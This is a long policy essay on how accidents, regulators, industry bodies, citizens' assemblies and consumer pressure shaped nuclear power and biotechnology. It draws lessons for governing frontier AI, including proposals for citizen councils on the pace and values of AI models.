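The worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania:

1. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. Its fuel was still producing heat.
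2. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped.
3. A light in the control room went out, which operators took to mean that the valve had closed. It showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
4. Emergency pumps started automatically. Another instrument misled the operators into thinking that the system had too much water, so they cut the flow.
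5. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve. About half of the core melted.

The containment building held, and the radiation dose to people nearby was very small on average. President Carter appointed a commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, that reported in October. It found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it put much of the blame on those who had trained them. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant, and the operators there had also cut the cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

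Kemeny's commission also criticised the NRC, which it thought had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook even though splitting the AEC had changed the regulator's legal duties. The commission warned that a plant could meet many regulations without being safe, because companies had come to treat compliance as the goal.

### Inspection by competitors who were not competing

The utilities decided to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the commission reported, and it opened in Atlanta in December 1979. INPO circulates lessons from accidents and near misses, and sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work and compare them with the best in the industry, and INPO then rates the plant.

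INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained its influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, so a careless company endangered everyone's investment. INPO's president showed the chief executives, gathered together, how each of their plants had performed, and most disliked being near the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and took the ratings into account when setting premiums.

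These pressures did not always work. INPO spent years complaining to the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet". INPO could learn more about a company than government inspectors could, but it needed the NRC's power to close a plant.

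American reactors became much more reliable. They ran at under 60% of their capacity around 1980 and nearly 90% by 2000, and emergency shutdowns became far rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and the sale of plants to specialist operators improved performance in the later years. INPO's system can also miss serious damage. At Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, acid ate a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, and neither INPO nor the NRC noticed before workers found it in 2002.

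INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. This makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but outsiders have to rely on the industry's account of what inspectors find. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats such industry groups as key to better safety in nuclear power and aviation. In nuclear power, outsiders caused much of the fear that made the voluntary effort work.

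### Did opponents make nuclear power expensive?

Supporters of nuclear power argue that opposing it was a serious mistake. They say protest led to excessive regulation, which made reactors unaffordable, so utilities burned coal instead, which has killed far more people than reactors have.

Good evidence supports parts of this claim. The physicist Bernard Cohen calculated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new requirements during the 1970s raised the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41% and the concrete by 27%. Regulators also changed the rules during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work while interest on their loans mounted. In 2016, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared reactor costs in seven countries and found that South Korea's costs per unit of capacity had fallen by about half over several decades. High costs are therefore not inherent in the technology.

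Other evidence suggests that reactor costs rose for reasons other than protest. In the United States, Lovering and colleagues found that costs nearly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. Rules caused some of that rise, but companies were also building much larger reactors before they had learned from the earlier ones. Critics led by Jonathan Koomey objected that the comparison hid much of the cost of delay by leaving out interest during construction. France had a standardised programme, a state utility and little effective opposition, but Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that its costs rose too. Later official accounts showed a gentler increase, but not the fall that supporters of nuclear power might expect.

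The most detailed American study, by Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), broke down plant construction costs by component. It found that "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision contributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused some of this extra work, but poor productivity and designs that were hard to build on site also caused a good deal of it. State regulators refused to let Shoreham's owner charge customers for well over $1 billion that they thought it had spent imprudently.

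Excessive rules are also hard to separate from necessary ones. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst critical of the industry, calculated in 1981 that the real cost of building reactors had risen 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants. He argued that regulators were responding to defects found in working reactors and trying to keep total risk from rising as the number of reactors grew. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island suggests some of those defects were real.

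Regulation was only one reason the American boom in reactor construction ended. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply after 1973, and interest rates soared. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Coal often replaced lost nuclear output. Austria built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, close to Zwentendorf. In the Tennessee Valley, two large nuclear plants shut in 1985 under the closer scrutiny that followed Three Mile Island. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants replaced most of the lost power, and that babies born afterwards in the most polluted counties weighed less. But not every cancelled reactor led to a new coal plant, because slower growth in demand meant many utilities needed neither.

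On balance, regulation and the industry's own mistakes both made American reactors considerably more expensive, and protest was one of several reasons for the regulation. The criticism about coal is stronger, because few opponents of a particular reactor had to say what should supply the electricity instead, and regulators weighed the dangers of a reactor without weighing those of a nearby coal plant.

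### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Mass opposition is not one of them, which is strange because protesters helped shape much of nuclear policy.

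Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI can be useful even where they differ, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. INPO is a good example, because American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could help a plant in Pennsylvania without losing his employer a customer. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, compete for customers and researchers, and may gain business from a rival's accident. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's report on similar competitive grounds.

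Shared reputation could still work in AI if people blamed the whole industry for one company's accident. The incidents of 2026 had begun to push developers in that direction, as their public support for pacing suggests. But developers had no common insurer with INPO's leverage, and the United States had no federal regulator able to shut down a model. Several works in Hatz's review propose partly avoiding the problem by having private auditors examine a company's governance and security while a public body runs the most safety-critical tests.

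The fight over data centres is a closer parallel to the test ban, because politicians can also deal with the harm that voters notice and leave the rest alone. Campaigners worried about the models need something like the baby teeth, a measurement from outside the companies that people can connect to their own lives. Records of what AI agents have done to hospitals, schools or public services might provide that, which benchmark scores do not.

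Protesters against nuclear weapons could also point to Hiroshima. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that AI has no comparable event, but warns against assuming that the shock of the bombings was enough to persuade governments to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create, and states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

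A society that rejects a nuclear reactor still needs electricity and may burn coal to get it. If it slows development of the most capable AI models, it can keep using the existing ones. The likelier risks are that work moves to a developer with weaker safeguards, or that useful research, such as in medicine, is delayed. Campaigners for a halt should have to estimate both risks.

Licensing also helped the opponents of Zwentendorf and Shoreham. Each reactor needed permission to start even after its owner had spent a fortune on it, which gave the public a last chance to refuse. In the United States at the end of 2026, a developer needed no such permission to begin using a model it had finished training.

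## How citizens' assemblies work and when their advice is followed

Austria's voters could only answer yes or no about the reactor at Zwentendorf. A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people several weekends to study a question and write their own answer, which governments are usually free to ignore.

### From a question to a vote

Whoever sets up an assembly normally chooses its question. In July 2016 the Irish parliament gave a new Citizens' Assembly five topics, listed on the assembly's website: the constitutional ban on abortion, the ageing population, fixed-term parliaments, the conduct of referendums, and climate change. Choosing the question gives organisers a good deal of power. For example, a council that has already decided to have a data centre can ask residents only where to put it.

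Organisers then select the members by lot, usually in two stages. They invite a large number of people at random, and draw the members from those who volunteer. They stratify the second draw by sorting the volunteers into groups and taking a fixed number from each, so that the assembly matches the population.

Suppose a country wants an assembly of 100 people, and 30% of its adults have degrees. The organisers send out 10,000 letters, and 400 people volunteer.

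| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 30% | 70% |
| Volunteers | 240 | 160 |
| Seats to expect from a simple draw | 60 | 40 |
| Seats in a stratified draw | 30 | 70 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 12.5% | about 44% |

Real assemblies balance several characteristics, such as age, sex and region, but stratification corrects only for what the organisers measure. In this example, 9,600 people never replied, and they may care much less about politics than the 400 who did. The European Union sent recruiters door to door in randomly chosen places for a 2026 panel on democracy, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. That probably reaches some people who would throw a letter away.

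In Ireland, the polling company Red C selected 99 members and 99 substitutes (Equality by Lot, *The allotted Irish Citizens’ Assembly sends its recommendations to the Oireachtas*, 2017). The assembly's chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, told a committee of the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's parliament, that she was satisfied the sample was representative "within the confines of what is possible" with 99 people. Selection by lot still depends on the honesty of the people running it. Early in 2018, after the assembly had finished its work on abortion, it emerged that a Red C recruiter had signed up seven replacement members through personal contacts.

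Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them and discuss the evidence, usually in small groups with a facilitator. The Irish assembly spent four weekends on abortion before voting at the fifth. Before the vote, members agreed first on the issues for the ballot papers and then on the exact wording, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment*.

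Once an assembly reports, officials' duties vary widely. Some only have to receive the report, while others must explain publicly, by a set date, why they accept or reject each recommendation. Neither duty requires them to adopt the recommendations.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban renewal, was tired of officials using the word for things that gave citizens no power. In 1969 she published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which has eight rungs in three groups:

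| Rungs, from the bottom | What citizens get | Arnstein's name for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Officials try to win them over or change their attitudes | Non-participation |
| Informing, consultation, placation | They hear the plans, give their views and may advise, but officials decide | Tokenism |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | They can bargain with officials, outvote them or run the programme | Citizen power |

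Most citizens' assemblies are on the fifth rung, placation, because members can advise at length but officials make the decision. Most of the November ballot measures on data centres gave residents more power, but voters had much less time to learn about the issue than assembly members do.

Arnstein was writing about poor neighbourhoods dealing with city hall, where giving residents more power usually meant giving it to the people most affected. Her ladder is less useful for judging an assembly chosen by lot. If 100 randomly selected people could make binding rules for a country, they would be near the top of the ladder, but everyone else would have lost their say.

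### Ireland and abortion

The Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution, adopted in 1983, gave the unborn and the pregnant woman an equal right to life, and so ruled out nearly all abortions. In April 2017 the assembly voted overwhelmingly to change it. Members then chose to replace or amend it rather than delete it. In a third vote, they decided that only parliament should have the power to legislate on abortion. The University Times described the three votes as "fraught and sometimes chaotic".

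Only 57% backed the option that won the third vote, The Journal reported. In a group this small, chance in who is selected could easily move a result by ten percentage points either way, so the vote couldn't show which option most of the country would have preferred after the same five weekends. The majority was larger the next day, when 64% supported allowing abortion without requiring a reason, though members disagreed about the time limit.

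In December 2017, a parliamentary committee that had studied the report recommended a referendum. It rejected the assembly's plan for a replacement clause but called for a much more liberal law, according to The University Times. The government asked voters to remove the ban and insert a line allowing parliament to legislate, close to what the assembly had wanted. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted yes, the Council of Europe records.

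Opponents said that the organisers had steered the assembly. The Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" that had "abandoned even the pretence of balance", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The charge is serious because an assembly's organisers choose the witnesses and can influence members through the order and framing of the evidence. But the Irish members refused to recommend simple repeal, which many pro-choice campaigners had hoped for. A year later, the whole electorate voted the same way as the assembly on the main question, though the organisers had neither selected nor briefed them. The referendum doesn't prove that the hearings were balanced, but it makes it hard to argue that the organisers manufactured a result the public would reject.

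### France and the climate

After a planned rise in the carbon tax fuelled the yellow vests protests, President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). He asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut France's emissions by at least 40% by 2030. According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2021), he promised that all their recommendations would go "unfiltered" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation.

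The members met over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and adopted 149 measures. The closest vote was on lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which 60% supported, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*. Macron committed to 146 of the measures and refused three, including the lower speed limit.

*Deliberating on Climate Action*, a study by researchers who observed the debates, raises a subtler version of the complaint about steering. It reports that members worked closely with the steering board, relied heavily on technical and legal experts, and had little room to express dissent because the process emphasised consensus. That may help explain why so many measures passed comfortably. It also meant that some of the strongest objections came up only after the convention had finished, when ministers and industries began reviewing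 the measures.

Critics said the government's climate law of July 2021 dropped or weakened many of the convention's proposals. Macron also gave up the promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, notes that some people had praised the convention as a democratic innovation while others considered it illegitimate. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state "making a promise it cannot keep".

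LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* describes an independent analysis which found that 20% of the convention's recommendations, or about 30 measures, had gone into effect. This was a bigger impact than people generally assumed. If Macron had promised to consider the proposals and reply to each, people might have called 30 a success.

### Why Ireland's assembly got further

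Part of the explanation is legal. Only a referendum could change the Irish constitution, so once parliament decided to act on the assembly's report, it had to hold one, and the result was binding. The assembly itself could not bind the state. Macron had promised things that were partly for parliament to decide. His constitutional referendum needed both chambers to approve the same text, and they could not agree on one.

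The Irish assembly also gave politicians a single main recommendation on abortion, which they could publicly accept or reject. The French assembly made 149 recommendations, many of which would cost some industry money. With a list that long, a government can adopt the cheap ones, weaken the others and still claim to have listened.

Political convenience probably mattered as well. Irish opinion had been moving towards a more liberal law for years, and the assembly let politicians take up a subject that many of them were afraid of. Some of the change might have come without the assembly. The same assembly used the same methods to consider fixed-term parliaments, and no referendum followed, so good deliberation was not enough to make politicians act.

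An assembly on the pace of AI could resemble either case. If it wrote a long list of safety rules, they would risk being treated like the French assembly's proposals, especially since the frontier developers have more lobbyists than the assembly would. Its answer to a narrow question, such as whether a developer should need a licence to train its next model, would be harder to ignore. The United States has no national referendum to turn that answer into law, but many states hold binding votes on ballot measures, and one of them could ask an assembly to write the measure.

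### What governments have done with public comments on AI

Most governments that consult the public about AI ask for written comments, but almost nobody sends them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of these consultations on how the government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the comments.

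| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with published weights | Roadmap for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Responses per million people | about 19 | about 1 | about 1.4 |
| What followed | Interim response that linked comments to actions | Report that mentioned the comments but did not show their effect | Final roadmap six days later, with the draft's structure and content |

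The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia published its draft two days before comments opened and did not attach it to the announcement. Academics sent 42 of the 73 responses Colombia received. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been responsive, because none had really changed policy as a result.

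That seems harsh on Australia, which also held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, with about 550 attendances, and set up a temporary expert group after submissions called for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno could judge influence only from what officials published or told them. Colombia's ministry told them it had used relevant comments, but citizens cannot check that from the country's roadmap. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation.

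### Forums run by AI companies

The companies have consulted many more people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a written set of principles used in training to shape a model's behaviour, and trained a model on it. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

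The experiment showed that a developer can turn public views into training material, but it did not give the public a continuing role. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, points out that a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

Other companies' projects also left the companies in charge. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, then held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. Rose, who worked on governance at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*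 (2026) that these forums have grown into a consortium of several companies.

Meta, then called Facebook, once promised to obey its users' votes on policy changes if at least 30% of users took part. In 2012 nearly nine in ten voters opposed a set of changes, but fewer than 1% of users had voted, so the company made the changes and abolished the votes. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, attributes the failure to low turnout. An assembly chosen by lot avoids that problem because it needs a few hundred willing people rather than hundreds of millions.

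### The EU panel of November 2026

A panel of about 150 people from all 27 EU countries worked on how to make European democracy more resilient. They met in Brussels in September, online in October and in Brussels again in November, finishing on the 22nd. A committee of experts advised them, and the whole panel voted on the final text, according to *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*, an account by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel.

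The panel gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times reported that AI was one of several topics, alongside social media, media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness. The recommendations on information and technology were mainly about reliable information and safer online spaces. The panel also called for people to benefit from new technology while its risks are managed, according to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. None of these was a proposal about how fast developers should train new models, and the Commission hadn't asked for one.

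The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* explains that handing them over does not create any rules. An earlier panel on the EU budget gives some idea of what may follow. The Commission attached that panel's recommendations to its budget proposal and invited the members to a feedback event in February 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *23 recommendations on the EU budget*. The members got an answer, unlike most people who commented on AI policy in the three countries Aaronson and Moreno studied.

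### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast to develop frontier AI. They argue that AI companies and the US and Chinese governments are in assurance games, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. That trust requires verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators invited by a company to judge it using thresholds the company set will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of companies and governments could help.

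But a government that thinks disaster unlikely may be in a prisoner's dilemma instead, and trust alone would not stop it from racing. The assembly would also depend on inspectors for its facts, and they would need access that only companies or governments can grant. Independence from governments would make the assembly more credible, but it would also mean that nobody had a duty to enforce the pace it chose.

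A citizens' assembly on AI could easily be too slow as well. In Ireland, 18 months passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum. At the rate METR estimated in January 2026, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 70-fold in that time. The EU panel took only nine weeks from first session to last, so the deliberation itself can be fairly quick. Recruiting members beforehand and getting politicians to act afterwards take much longer.

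In her other essay, Landemore tries to solve this in three stages. Within months, AI models would consult huge numbers of people through services such as ChatGPT and draft a global constitution for AI. People would then debate the draft online, and local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could change or replace it. She acknowledges that the models may distort the first stage, and cites an investigation by The Economist that found many of them expressed more extreme values than the average respondent in an international survey. The companies that the constitution is meant to guide would also run the models that summarise the public's views.

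No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break daily, though it has gained influence over decades. She also suggests those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. Governments and companies would have to agree to impose those penalties, because the assembly could not force them to.

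DemocracyNext's *AI governance* answers the complaint about speed differently, suggesting that deliberation could slow things down just enough to make legitimate decisions. But an assembly slows AI development only if developers have to wait for it to finish.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could decide in advance how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials kept to those limits. Specialists would diagnose the incident itself. This division of work answers much of the objection that AI is too technical for ordinary people. The Irish members managed difficult medical and legal evidence, and a review board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged the safety of gene research in the 1970s. A further problem with AI is that specialists disagree about how dangerous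 it is. Members would have to weigh rival experts, so whoever picked the experts would have a lot of influence.

### The Citizens' Track and Frazier's council

The Citizens' Track on AI governance is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international talks. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), its white paper came out on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. Under its proposal, community assemblies around the world would send their findings to what the campaign calls "docking points" in the talks. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, describes these as places where leaders would "hear, consider and engage with" the evidence.

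So leaders who signed up would have to listen, but nobody would have to act, which is about what the EU panel already gets. The campaign might still be worthwhile, since international meetings on AI have excluded much of the world and officials can't respond to people they never hear from. Citizens' Track on AI shows that the campaign was holding workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. With little extra effort, it could also ask for more, such as a written reply to each recommendation before the next UN dialogue.

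Frazier's proposal, the People's AI Constitution Council, is much more specific about who has to act. It would work like this:

1. A lottery picks 100 people from across the United States for two-year terms, and they spend three months learning about AI.
2. Developers and research organisations submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too, if it has 100,000 signatures.
3. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests how models trained on each constitution behave and points out risks.
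4. The council picks three. To qualify for federal contracts, a developer has to train its model on one of them.

The government would have to follow the council when buying AI. Developers could refuse, but they would lose the contracts. Frazier expects few to refuse, and thinks businesses would also start to prefer models that met the standard. States could do something similar. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) mentions AI tools that California's state employees, North Dakota's legislative staff and the Los Angeles courts already use.

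This comes close to delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, but only over a small area. The council could affect how a model behaves when a federal employee uses it, but not how fast its developer trains the next one or what precautions it takes during testing. A developer could also keep a different model for its own research. All three winning constitutions might come from developers, if few outsiders could write one that did well in CAISI's tests. And since government and industry experts would write the members' training materials, opponents could complain that the members were steered, as the Pro Life Campaign did in Ireland, and there would be no referendum to test that complaint.

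The more power a council like this has, the more it matters that voters can't elect or remove its members. Frazier answers partly that Congress is too distrusted for this task, but voters can at least remove members of Congress. His scheme keeps some democratic control because elected officials would have to create the council, and their successors could abolish it by changing the purchasing rules.

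## How scientists, a city and consumers constrained biotechnology

By 1977 scientists, a federal agency and a city council had all restricted research with recombinant DNA, also known as gene splicing. Twenty years later, European shoppers and supermarkets drove genetically modified food off most shelves. Biologists could restrain one another and a funder could withhold grants, but customers had a power over companies that both largely lacked.

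### The scientists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment that would put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed that part of the work after a microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson was not a neutral historian, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it issued its rules on such experiments.

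By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. Berg chaired a small committee for the National Academy of Sciences, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee also asked the NIH to write safety guidelines and called for an international conference early the next year, so the pause seemed likely to last only a few months.

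About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and discussed matching each type of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment meant better laboratories. Biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be legally liable and predicted that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks these warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The next morning they voted to let most work resume with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, and Stanley Cohen, who complained that he had not seen the amended wording.

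The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, built for the most dangerous organisms. A P3 laboratory had air locks and restricted access. The guidelines also graded biological containment. At the EK2 grade, no more than about one in 100 million of the engineered bacteria should survive outside the laboratory.

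### Why biologists complied

As far as anyone knows, biologists observed the 1974 pause. Their field was small, and most in the United States depended on NIH funding, so a scientist who ignored the pause risked losing future grants and angering colleagues.

Little money was at stake because the techniques had no practical application yet, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975). But universities had begun to expect practical uses. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the pause. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976.

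In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the NIH guidelines while racing to clone the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin. They used a carrier for the gene that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* calls the breach inadvertent. When the researchers discovered it, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically worse and less safe. They announced their success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The rules made them start again, but the public had to rely on the laboratory to disclose the breach.

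The guidelines also applied only to institutions that took NIH money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research more widely, but none became law. Cook-Deegan's history of in vitro fertilisation shows that a funder has little control once researchers find money elsewhere. The US government stopped funding that research in 1980 because the board that had to review it no longer existed. Private clinics continued the work using patients' fees, and federal officials lost their most direct means of controlling or monitoring it.

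### Who was missing at Asilomar

Berg chose the final list of participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. The campaign group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had a part in the decision. Several of the signers were geneticists. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that scientists alone had decided to start and end the moratorium.

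The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. This probably helped participants reach agreement in three and a half days, since biologists could at least estimate whether a bacterium would survive in a sewer but had no special competence to say whether anyone should edit a human embryo. But because the conference was so widely praised, people could easily mistake its conclusions about containment for conclusions about the whole technology.

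By the late 1970s most experts thought the original fears were exaggerated, and at the end of 1978 the NIH began relaxing its rules substantially. Watson regretted ever supporting the pause. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge Asilomar by harms that never appeared, because nobody there could have known they wouldn't. The pause lasted only about seven months, and was less of a burden than the years in which researchers had to do some harmless experiments in scarce high-containment laboratories.

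### A city reviews its laboratories

Some Harvard professors objected to the university's plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had a long-running feud with Harvard, held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5 to 4 in July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium.

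The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. City manager James Sullivan appointed its nine members rather than drawing them by lot. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a board of supporters and opponents because the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of biologists because they had already taken sides, and their disagreement was the reason for the review. He instead chose people who did not do gene research: a nurse, a nun who helped run a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a community activist, a researcher in environmental policy, two former councillors (one of them also a former mayor) and the city's health commissioner.

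The board met twice a week through the autumn, heard scientists from both sides and held public debates. In December, after about four months, its members unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. According to Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides, both praised the board's work. Meselson's only reservation was that one precaution seemed strict enough for a P4 laboratory.

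On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed the board's rules by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went further than the federal guidelines in several ways:

| | NIH guidelines | Cambridge ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Institutions with NIH funding | Everyone in the city |
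| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |
| Most hazardous permitted work | Allowed with the highest containment | Banned |
| P3 experiments | Biological containment depended on the experiment | At least EK2 in every case |
| Oversight | A committee at each institution | The same, with a technician and a community member, plus a city committee that could inspect |

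Laboratories also had to test their engineered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to check whether bacteria had got into workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Time's *Doomsday* called the standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's. That description fits universities, which already had to follow the NIH guidelines, but the change was much bigger for private companies, which until then had no binding rules.

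The moratorium delayed Harvard very little, because its P3 laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977. MIT, which already had some P3 laboratories, lost more time. Councillor Barbara Ackerman, who guided the ordinance through, thought a ban would be useless. If scientists could not work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

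Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The council revived the review board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing, and in 1981 it replaced approval of each experiment with permits for whole facilities. Cambridge Day reports that officials at the biotechnology company Biogen said the settled review process was part of the city's appeal. That account comes from Sam Lipson, who ran the city's programme, and companies also had reason to want to be near Harvard and MIT. The ordinance may have attracted few of them, but it did not drive the industry away.

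Like Asilomar, however, Cambridge considered only whether experiments were safe. In 2015 laboratories in the city were running up to two dozen experiments with CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. The city could not consider how the results would be used because, Lipson said, it had never received authority over "end use".

### Europe stops approving modified crops

After the arguments among biologists and councillors over laboratories, the dispute in Europe was about food. In 1996 American farmers began growing soybeans engineered to survive a weedkiller, and shipped them to Europe mixed with ordinary beans. That March, the British government had admitted that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with "mad cow" disease, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Shoppers gained nothing from trusting the experts again, because the new soybeans benefited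 farmers and Monsanto, which sold both the seed and the weedkiller.

British shoppers had accepted some modified food. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold clearly labelled tomato purée made from modified tomatoes, at a lower price than ordinary purée. They sold about 1.8 million cans before withdrawing it in 1999. People seem to have objected less when they had a choice and benefited, for example from a lower price.

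Campaigners put most of their effort into retailers. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed modified ingredients from its own products in 1998. In the spring of 1999 Sainsbury's and Tesco did the same, and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed. Rachel Schurman and William Munro argue in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) that this was possible because a few supermarket chains controlled most food sales, competed on reputation and could buy ordinary soya elsewhere at little extra cost. Once one chain had dropped modified ingredients, competition made the others more cautious, because they had more to lose by keeping them.

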